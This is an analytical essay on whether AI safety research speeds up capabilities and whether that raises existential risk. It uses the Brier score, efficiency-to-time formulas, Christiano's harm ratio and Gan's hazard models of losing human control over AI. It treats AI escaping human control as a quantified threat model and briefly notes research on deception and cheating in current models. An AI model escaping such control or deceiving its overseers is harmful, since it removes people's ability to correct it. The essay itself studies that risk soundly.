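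The choice of measure can matter as much as the topic. Two common measures score how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score has a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on a general knowledge test, while root mean square calibration error has a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score also rewards correct answers, so a more knowledgeable model does better on it even if its confidence matches its accuracy no more closely.

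None of this shows that safety research made models more capable. The correlations are between scores of models that already existed, and they arise mostly because greater capability raises safety scores. A larger model avoids more misconceptions for the same reason that it answers more medical questions correctly, and it would do so even if safety researchers had never published anything.

Even when scores on a safety benchmark correlate highly with capability, as TruthfulQA scores do, a team can raise a model's score without making it better at anything else. A method may still be harmful when the correlation is low. Resistance to misuse correlated negatively with capability, but a model that is hard to misuse is easier to sell.

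The results suggest looking for capability gains in fields that judge their methods by benchmarks that mostly measure capability, because researchers there can succeed by making models more capable. Ren and colleagues think this has happened in much of scalable oversight, and cite work on step-by-step feedback and mathematics. Their sample contained no interpretability benchmarks, so it can't help with the dispute about H3. The models are also old by now, and Ren and colleagues advise rechecking the correlations as training methods change.

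Citations are more direct evidence, since they connect one piece of research to another, but counting them would measure the effect on capabilities poorly in all three cases. H3 cites Anthropic's study, which shows that the study was used but not how long the work would have taken without it. OpenAI's staff could have used ideas from *Let's Verify Step by Step* in o1 without citing it, because OpenAI published no full account of o1. A paper that cites RLHF to criticise it would count the same as one that uses it to build a better product.

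Safety and capabilities research are also hard to count separately because no clean line divides them. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to define capabilities work so that governments or companies could limit it. They say the boundary is too fuzzy for any definition to pick out exactly the work that improves capabilities, and they would rather their definition include some harmless work than miss some that matters.

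### Turning an idea into time

Most safety papers that help capabilities at all probably do so by making it slightly more efficient to train or use a model. To compare that gain with the risk from AI arriving earlier, we need to estimate how many days or months sooner it brings advanced AI.

Ho and colleagues estimate how quickly efficiency improves. They looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family Meta used the same methods and changed the amount of computing, so the differences show how much capability extra computing buys. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units each time computing grew by a factor of *e*, about 2.7. The leading models have improved by 0.297 units a year more than their extra computing explains. Better algorithms and data have therefore cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of

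exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

each year.

Suppose an idea lets developers reach the same capability with *x* times less computing, and efficiency normally grows by a factor of *g* each year. Ordinary progress would take

ln *x* / ln *g*

years to provide the same saving. With *g* at 6, an idea worth 10% (*x* = 1.1) is worth about 19 days, and one that doubles efficiency is worth about 4.6 months.

These figures assume the amount of computing stays the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the computing used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If both trends continue, their combined gain is a factor of 30 each year, and a 10% improvement brings the next capability forward by only about ten days.

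| Yearly growth | A 1% idea | A 10% idea | An idea that doubles efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency 2 times, computing unchanged | 5 days | 50 days | 12 months |
| Efficiency 6 times, computing unchanged | 2 days | 19 days | 4.6 months |
| Efficiency 6 times, computing 5 times | 1 day | 10 days | 2.4 months |
| Efficiency 50 times, computing unchanged | 1 day | 9 days | 2.1 months |

The range in the table is wide because the estimates vary widely. The central estimates for the three Llama families are 4, 5 and 20, and Ho and colleagues put the full range at 1 to 50. The safety report cites an older estimate of 2 to 6.

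It isn't clear which row fits best today. On Ho and colleagues' figures, better algorithms and data account for a little over half of recent progress, and *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of 60% or 80%. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that a large part of the recent gains came from better algorithms. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that he also said Anthropic had trained most of the year's Claude models, including some that were ahead of all competitors, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He added that computing remains important. If leading companies can advance without much larger training runs, the rows with unchanged computing fit better, and an idea is worth more time.

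On the other hand, an idea saves less time when progress is faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for how well its models predict text before reinforcement learning. By this measure, the models have improved about seven times as fast since early 2026 as they did from 2022 to 2025. If all progress had sped up that much, an idea that once saved ten days would now save about a day and a half. But as Kaplan points out, this measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so it would miss most of what RLHF or step-by-step feedback contributed.

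An idea's value can also depend on the size of the model. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a design that improves efficiency by 10% in a small training run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. On the table's third row, the smaller gain is worth ten days and the larger almost five months. Safety researchers outside the big companies can usually afford only small runs, so they could badly underestimate what they have found. They could also overestimate it, since many improvements disappear in larger models.

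How much a safety paper advances capabilities also depends on the kind of idea it contributes. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's published methods and each year's public data. From 2019 to 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient, or about 24% a year. Interpretability papers like the one behind H3 mostly suggest new designs, so at this scale they contribute to the smaller source of progress. The experiment left out reinforcement learning, where RLHF and step-by-step feedback would matter most.

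The formula gives absurd results if the measure of capability is wrong. People preferred an InstructGPT model to one about 135 times its size. If that counted as making training 135 times as efficient, RLHF would have brought AI forward by 2.7 years, using the table's second row. But people were judging how well the models followed instructions, and the small model still couldn't do most of what only a much larger one can.

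The formula also assumes that nobody else would have found the idea. If another group would have published it three months later, publishing it first would barely change when a dangerous system five years away arrives. An idea brings that system forward by the full amount only if others would have missed it for years, and that doesn't seem true of either H3 or step-by-step feedback.

Money and attention have more lasting effects. The investment that followed ChatGPT paid for chips and drew people into the field, and those chips and people would still have been there after a rival released a similar product. If a piece of safety research has brought powerful AI forward by more than a few days, it is therefore most likely RLHF, through the popularity of ChatGPT. Not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed powerful AI by one to sixteen weeks, according to the guesses of the two people who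 debated the question in most detail.

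## Whether faster AI progress raises existential risk

Even if RLHF brought powerful AI forward by several weeks, that did harm only if earlier arrival increases existential risk. In the inequality *a* × *r* > *s*, *r* is the existential risk added by each month of earlier arrival. Two published sets of guesses imply values of *r* that differ by a factor of about thirty, and some arguments imply that *r* is negative, meaning that earlier arrival reduces the risk.

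### Christiano's three numbers

Paul Christiano suggested a simple way to compare the harm and the good, which a forum post from 2023, *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research*, quotes. It uses three quantities:

- *A* is the number of people working on existential safety as a share of all AI researchers. Christiano puts it at 1% or 10%, depending on how broadly one counts.
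- *B* is how much these people speed up capabilities if they ignore side effects, compared with how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly. He guesses 10%.
- *C* is how many times worse it is to bring capabilities forward by a month than it is good to bring safety research forward by a month. He guesses about 10.

The ratio of harm to good is *A* × *B* × *C*. If *A* is 10%, this is 0.1 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.1, so safety researchers who ignore side effects do a tenth as much harm as good. If *A* is 1%, they do a hundredth as much harm as good.

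Whether safety research as a whole does more harm than good depends mostly on *C*. *A* is a headcount, so it can't be far off. The harm would cancel the good only if *B* were 100%, meaning that safety researchers help capabilities as much by accident as they could on purpose. *C* has no such ceiling, because if AI arrives a month sooner, everyone preparing for it loses a month, including regulators and people building defences. Christiano therefore asks how many other kinds of work are as important as safety research, and mentions 2, 10 and 100 as possible answers. If the answer is 100, *C* is about 100, and the harm equals the good at the higher value of *A*.

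He thought *C* had been much lower than 10 in the past and would rise as the world began to respond to AI. It probably has risen, because governments now have laws like California's SB 53 to implement, and they too lose time when AI comes early.

For a single paper, *B* matters just as much, because one paper can help capabilities far more than the average paper does. The post tries to adapt the model to single papers but concedes that real numbers are almost impossible to find. Its author later endorsed it less strongly, after accepting a criticism from Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, that newcomers are bad at judging how dangerous their work is and worry about it too much. One commenter added that irreversible consequences are "not that huge of a deal", since almost any internet comment has them, and that one needs to show they are large. That seems right, and is a good reason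 to try to estimate *r*.

### Danger by the month and danger by the step

In 2014, Bostrom distinguished *state risk*, which builds up for as long as people stay in a dangerous situation, from *step risk*, which comes from making a particular change. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) applies a similar distinction to technological progress in general and calls the second kind *transition risk*.

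Faster AI progress reduces risks that build up over time, because people are exposed to them for less time. It doesn't reduce risks that come with each advance, and it leaves less time to check each advance for danger. AI probably involves both kinds of risk. The longer people use a model, the more chances it has to do something disastrous. Training a stronger model is dangerous however long the developers took to get there, because nobody knows what it will be like.

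Suppose the model now in use carries a hazard of 0.01 a month, and training its successor carries a one-time hazard of 0.24. Hazards add up, and a total hazard of *H* gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*). If the developers train the successor after a year, the total is 0.12 + 0.24 = 0.36, which gives a 30% chance of catastrophe. If they train it after six months, the total is 0.06 + 0.24 = 0.30 and the chance is 26%, so hurrying reduces the risk in this example.

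But this assumes nobody learns anything in the meantime. Suppose instead that each month of safety research cuts every later hazard by about 8%.

| | Successor after 12 months | Successor after 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody learns how to make AI safer | 30% | 26% |
| Safety research cuts later hazards by 8% a month | 15% | 17% |

With learning, hurrying adds two points of risk instead of removing four. The hazards are invented, but the reversal doesn't depend on these numbers. Slower progress helps only if people use the time to learn or prepare. The economist Li Gan, summarising a later version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work, says they show that faster technological development can lower total risk when standing still isn't safe.

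### Gan's model

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, combines both kinds of danger with safety research. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI. At any moment, the hazard per month is

[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × rate of advance] × e^(−*S*).

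Capability, *F*, runs from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end. *h*(*F*) is the state risk of having AI at that level, and *k*(*F*) is the step risk for each unit of capability gained. The stock of safety knowledge, *S*, reduces both risks in the same proportion. At the usual level of safety research, *S* grows by 0.086 a month, so a year of research multiplies both risks from then on by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36.

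At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Three quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of the capability scale. AI crosses that half in only the last three months because it is by then speeding up its own development.

In this model, slower capabilities research gives people more time to learn before each new level but also exposes them to each level for longer. With Gan's numbers, the extra learning matters much more than the longer exposure. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, slowing down would raise the risk. So in this model, someone who thinks current safety research achieves almost nothing should be less worried about the speed of progress, even though they should be more worried about AI overall.

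Gan also considers a case in which safety work advances capabilities. It assumes that computing spent on safety advances capabilities a fifth as much as the same computing spent on capabilities research. A regulator makes the company raise safety's share of its computing from 5% to 14.5%, and the company takes the difference from the computing it uses to serve customers.

| | Chance of catastrophe |
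|---|---|
| Safety gets 5% of computing | 75.00% |
| Safety gets 14.5% and doesn't advance capabilities | 58.05% |
| Safety gets 14.5% and also advances capabilities | 58.68% |

The side effect cancels only 0.63 points of a 17-point improvement. Gan's equations imply that the side effect ends the period about six days earlier.

The side effect changes the best policy more than it changes the risk. Because customers get better models a little sooner, the regulator could take more computing from them and use it for safety without leaving them worse off than planned. A regulator who knew about the side effect in advance could have reduced the risk by another 5.44 points. Gan therefore finds that knowing whether safety work advances capabilities is worth more to the regulator than knowing whether safety research is productive.

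Given the model, this is good evidence that a modest side effect needn't outweigh the benefits of safety research. But the model covers a single company that does its own safety research and gives nothing to competitors. The figure of one fifth is also an assumption, and a particular paper could have a much larger side effect.

### How much safety a month has to buy

Gan doesn't calculate when a single paper is worth publishing, but the hazard formula gives a break-even point under a few assumptions:

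1. Safety knowledge grows at the same rate every month.
2. The paper moves every later capability date forward once, by the same amount, so AI spends as long at each level as it would have anyway.
3. What the paper teaches about safety is in use before the dangerous levels arrive, and it works on stronger models.

If the paper brings AI forward by *m* months, *S* will be lower by 0.086*m* when each level arrives. The rest of the formula stays the same. So the paper has to add at least 0.086*m* to *S* to break even, which means cutting every later hazard by

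1 − e^(−0.086*m*).

| How much sooner AI arrives | How much the paper must cut every later hazard |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.3% |
| 4 days | 1.1% |
| 10 days | 2.8% |
| 1 month | 8.2% |
| 8 weeks | 15% |

Four days is close to Christiano's guess about his own work on RLHF and early language models, and it is easy to believe that this work made later AI 1% less likely to cause a catastrophe. Eight weeks is within the range his critic suggested for RLHF. A 15% cut in that risk is much harder to believe, because most of the safety methods meant to build on RLHF didn't work well at first. The disagreement over days or weeks is therefore large enough to change the conclusion.

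Put another way, to break even, a paper that brings AI forward by a month must teach people as much about safety as they would have learned from all sources in that month. In Gan's calibration, half of that learning needs no dedicated computing, because it comes from things like studying models that customers already use. The paper must therefore teach as much as two months of the learning that does need dedicated computing.

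If that part counts as safety research, Christiano's *C* is 2 in this model. For *C* to be 10, nine tenths of the learning would have to come from other sources, and Gan also tries that share. The model leaves out new laws and better defences, and including them would raise *C* further.

For most papers, both the safety benefit and the speedup to AI are tiny. Suppose safety researchers publish 500 papers a month and that these account for half of what people learn about safety. The average paper then contributes a thousandth of a month's learning, so its benefit outweighs its harm unless it brings AI forward by more than about 44 minutes. If Christiano is right that the whole field speeds up capabilities by about 1%, the average paper brings AI forward by less than one minute and is clearly worth publishing. The case against publishing is clear when a paper contains nothing useful for safety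 and saves capabilities researchers a day.

The assumption about timing is the most likely to be wrong. If people learn faster with stronger models to study, a paper that brings all the dates forward now removes a month of learning from weak models, so it does less harm than the table suggests. An idea that mainly speeds up the last few months before the most dangerous systems does more harm because it shortens the best period for learning, though it also reduces the time people are exposed to state risk.

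### Guesses behind the numbers

Gan describes the calibration as a scenario rather than an estimate. Most of it comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and proposes policies.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the period at full speed | 18 months | The AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75%, with 25% as a lower case | The AI Futures Project's judgement, with a lower case for comparison |
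| Chance of catastrophe under strict safety rules | 40% | The AI Futures Project's judgement, which Gan treats as the effect of a year's pause |
| Growth of safety knowledge | 0.086 a month | Calculated to fit the 40% |
| Share of the hazard that is state risk | Half | Gan's assumption |
| Growth of computing | Doubles every six months | Gan's assumption, based on a fast case |

The figure of 0.36 for a year's research is therefore mostly a restatement of the 40% judgement. Gan (2026) says in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured, in units of hazard, how productive safety research is. Measurements exist for some less important inputs. For example, Anthropic's spending on computing roughly doubled every six months between mid-2025 and mid-2026, and about 6% of its research computing went to safety in one week of 2026.

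The model also assumes that the danger ends when the period does, perhaps because an AI system that people still control helps them control its successors. If the danger continues after that, the chance of catastrophe at full speed can exceed 99%.

Under all these guesses, moving every date a month earlier raises the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 78%, or from 25% to about 27% in the lower case. So *r* is two or three percentage points a month. It would be lower if AI were much less dangerous than assumed here, or if safety research were much less productive.

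### Other dangers that AI might reduce

If people could build a superintelligence that did what they wanted, it might protect them from pandemics, wars and asteroids, so delaying it could leave them exposed to these dangers for longer. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) weighs this longer exposure against the benefit of waiting, using estimates of the non-AI risks from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*.

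McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that solving the alignment problem would take about 50 years. On these guesses, each year of delay removes about one percentage point of risk. State risks such as nuclear war, climate change and natural pandemics add about 0.003% per year, roughly 300 times less. If these were the only other dangers, humanity could wait centuries with little added risk.

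New technologies are a bigger worry. Ord puts the existential risk this century from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, from unforeseen human-made dangers at 1 in 30, and from other human-made dangers at 1 in 50. Together these come to about 8%, compared with 10% for AI. If a well-behaved superintelligence came first, it might help people face the other dangers. But getting it sooner would leave less time to make it behave well. McAleese thinks this could cancel the advantage, and would rather slow down the other dangerous technologies as well as AI.

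These figures only weakly support hurrying. Spread evenly over a century, the 8% risk is less than 0.1% a year, which is under a tenth of the risk reduction McAleese expects from a year of alignment research. Hurrying makes sense if most of the other danger falls within the next eight years or so, or if alignment research is a tenth as productive as McAleese guesses. If Nielsen is right that AI will create some of the other danger, delaying AI could delay part of that danger too.

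One percentage point a year is about 0.08 points a month. The figure from Gan's scenario is about thirty times higher, mainly because the scenario places most of the danger in a short period when safety research is very productive. McAleese wrote before ChatGPT and averaged over decades. AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, so a month probably matters more than McAleese's average implies, but this doesn't show that Gan's figure is right.

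### Sudden jumps after a delay

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argues that avoiding RLHF would have slowed AI progress at first but made it faster and more abrupt later, because people would have kept underestimating AI and then rushed to catch up when they realised how good it was. He would prefer the first training runs for AI that transforms the world to cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion. One reason to agree, according to McAleese, is that more groups can afford to build dangerous AI when it is cheap, and small groups may have no money for safety staff.

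Christiano also thinks people will do most of the useful safety work when they have systems that are close to dangerous. On this view, losing a month in 2018 did little harm because few people were working to reduce the risk. He expects these effects to cancel most of the benefit of slowing AI down by avoiding RLHF.

That argument is weaker now than when he made it. Safety researchers can already study deception and cheating in the models people use, so the valuable months for safety research may have begun. Gan cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argues that current models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. If so, bringing AI forward by a month now sacrifices more safety research than it used to.

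In Gan's model, by contrast, a jump that follows an early pause can lower the total risk, even if nobody learns anything from the pause. If a company pauses early while its stock of chips keeps growing, it later passes through the dangerous levels faster. This reduces state risk and leaves step risk unchanged, because step risk depends only on how far capability advances. The model leaves out how badly a government or a public might cope with sudden change, which is a large part of what worries Christiano.

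One commenter replied to Christiano that it would be better to decide together not to rush forward after the delay. That would solve the problem, but someone deciding whether to publish one paper can't count on it. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* answers Christiano more generally that merely plausible arguments for advancing capabilities aren't enough. This standard seems too strict for a safety paper with a small side effect, since the arguments for large harm are often only plausible too. It is more persuasive when applied to people who deliberately build stronger AI to study it.

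### Who gets faster

So far *r* has been the same no matter which company speeds up. But a careful company that is ahead of its rivals can use some of its lead to work on safety, and a published paper may help those rivals more than it helps the leader.

Gan's formula for a pause at the start of the period shows how much a lead could be worth. It assumes that the leader stops capabilities research for the whole of its lead, continues its usual safety research, and then resumes capabilities research at full speed.

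| Length of the pause | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| 3 months | 66% |
| 6 months | 57% |
| 11 months | 43% |
| 12 months | 40% |

Shortening the leading company's lead from twelve months to eleven raises existential risk by two to three points, about as much as AI arriving a month sooner. So a paper can do harm by helping competitors catch up, even if the leading company learns nothing from it.

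*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how quickly a follower catches up with a leader. The follower does its own research and picks up ideas from the leader, more of them when the gap is larger. In the model, a follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has fewer new ideas left to copy as it gets closer, so it takes 12 months to close the gap instead of six. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would take 4.4 months.

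Publishing lets ideas spread faster. If they spread 10% faster, Gan's equation gives about 11.6 months instead of 12, so the leader loses almost two weeks. Safety papers probably account for only a small part of the spread, because rivals also hire one another's staff, study one another's products and read capabilities papers. If one paper made ideas spread 0.1% faster, the leader would lose about three hours in all, and a very small safety benefit would make up for that. The leader could lose much more time if a paper revealed the method behind its best model.

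The lead also improves safety only if the leader uses it for safety research. A company that would go at full speed regardless does no more of this research with a 12-month lead than with a one-month lead. People who distrust the leading company may even prefer a smaller lead, so that the company has less power over everyone else, though a closer race could make it more reckless, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

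Some developers would also accept more risk than is good for humanity. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) gives the example of a government threatened by nuclear war, which has more to gain from deploying a superintelligence quickly. Suppose this government will deploy one if the chance of catastrophe is below 6%, while humanity as a whole should wait until it is below 1%. At 10%, nobody deploys it. If a published safety method then cuts the chance to 5%, the government goes ahead, and everyone faces a 5% risk they didn't face before. A further method that cut the chance to 0.5% would make deployment worthwhile for everyone. Partial progress on safety can therefore leave humanity worse off than no progress, as in Krueger's ditch of danger.

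Openness might slow AI down if it went far enough. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three companies race through the same period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set their speed to serve their joint interests, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be about 4%. They would choose that slower speed without a rule if they all published every capabilities finding immediately. None could then get ahead, and each would bear the full risk it added because its research would make all of their models more dangerous.

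Gan points out that in practice, releases come late, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. If only a safety team publishes, and every company keeps its best capabilities research secret, the team gives some help to those who are behind but doesn't end the race.
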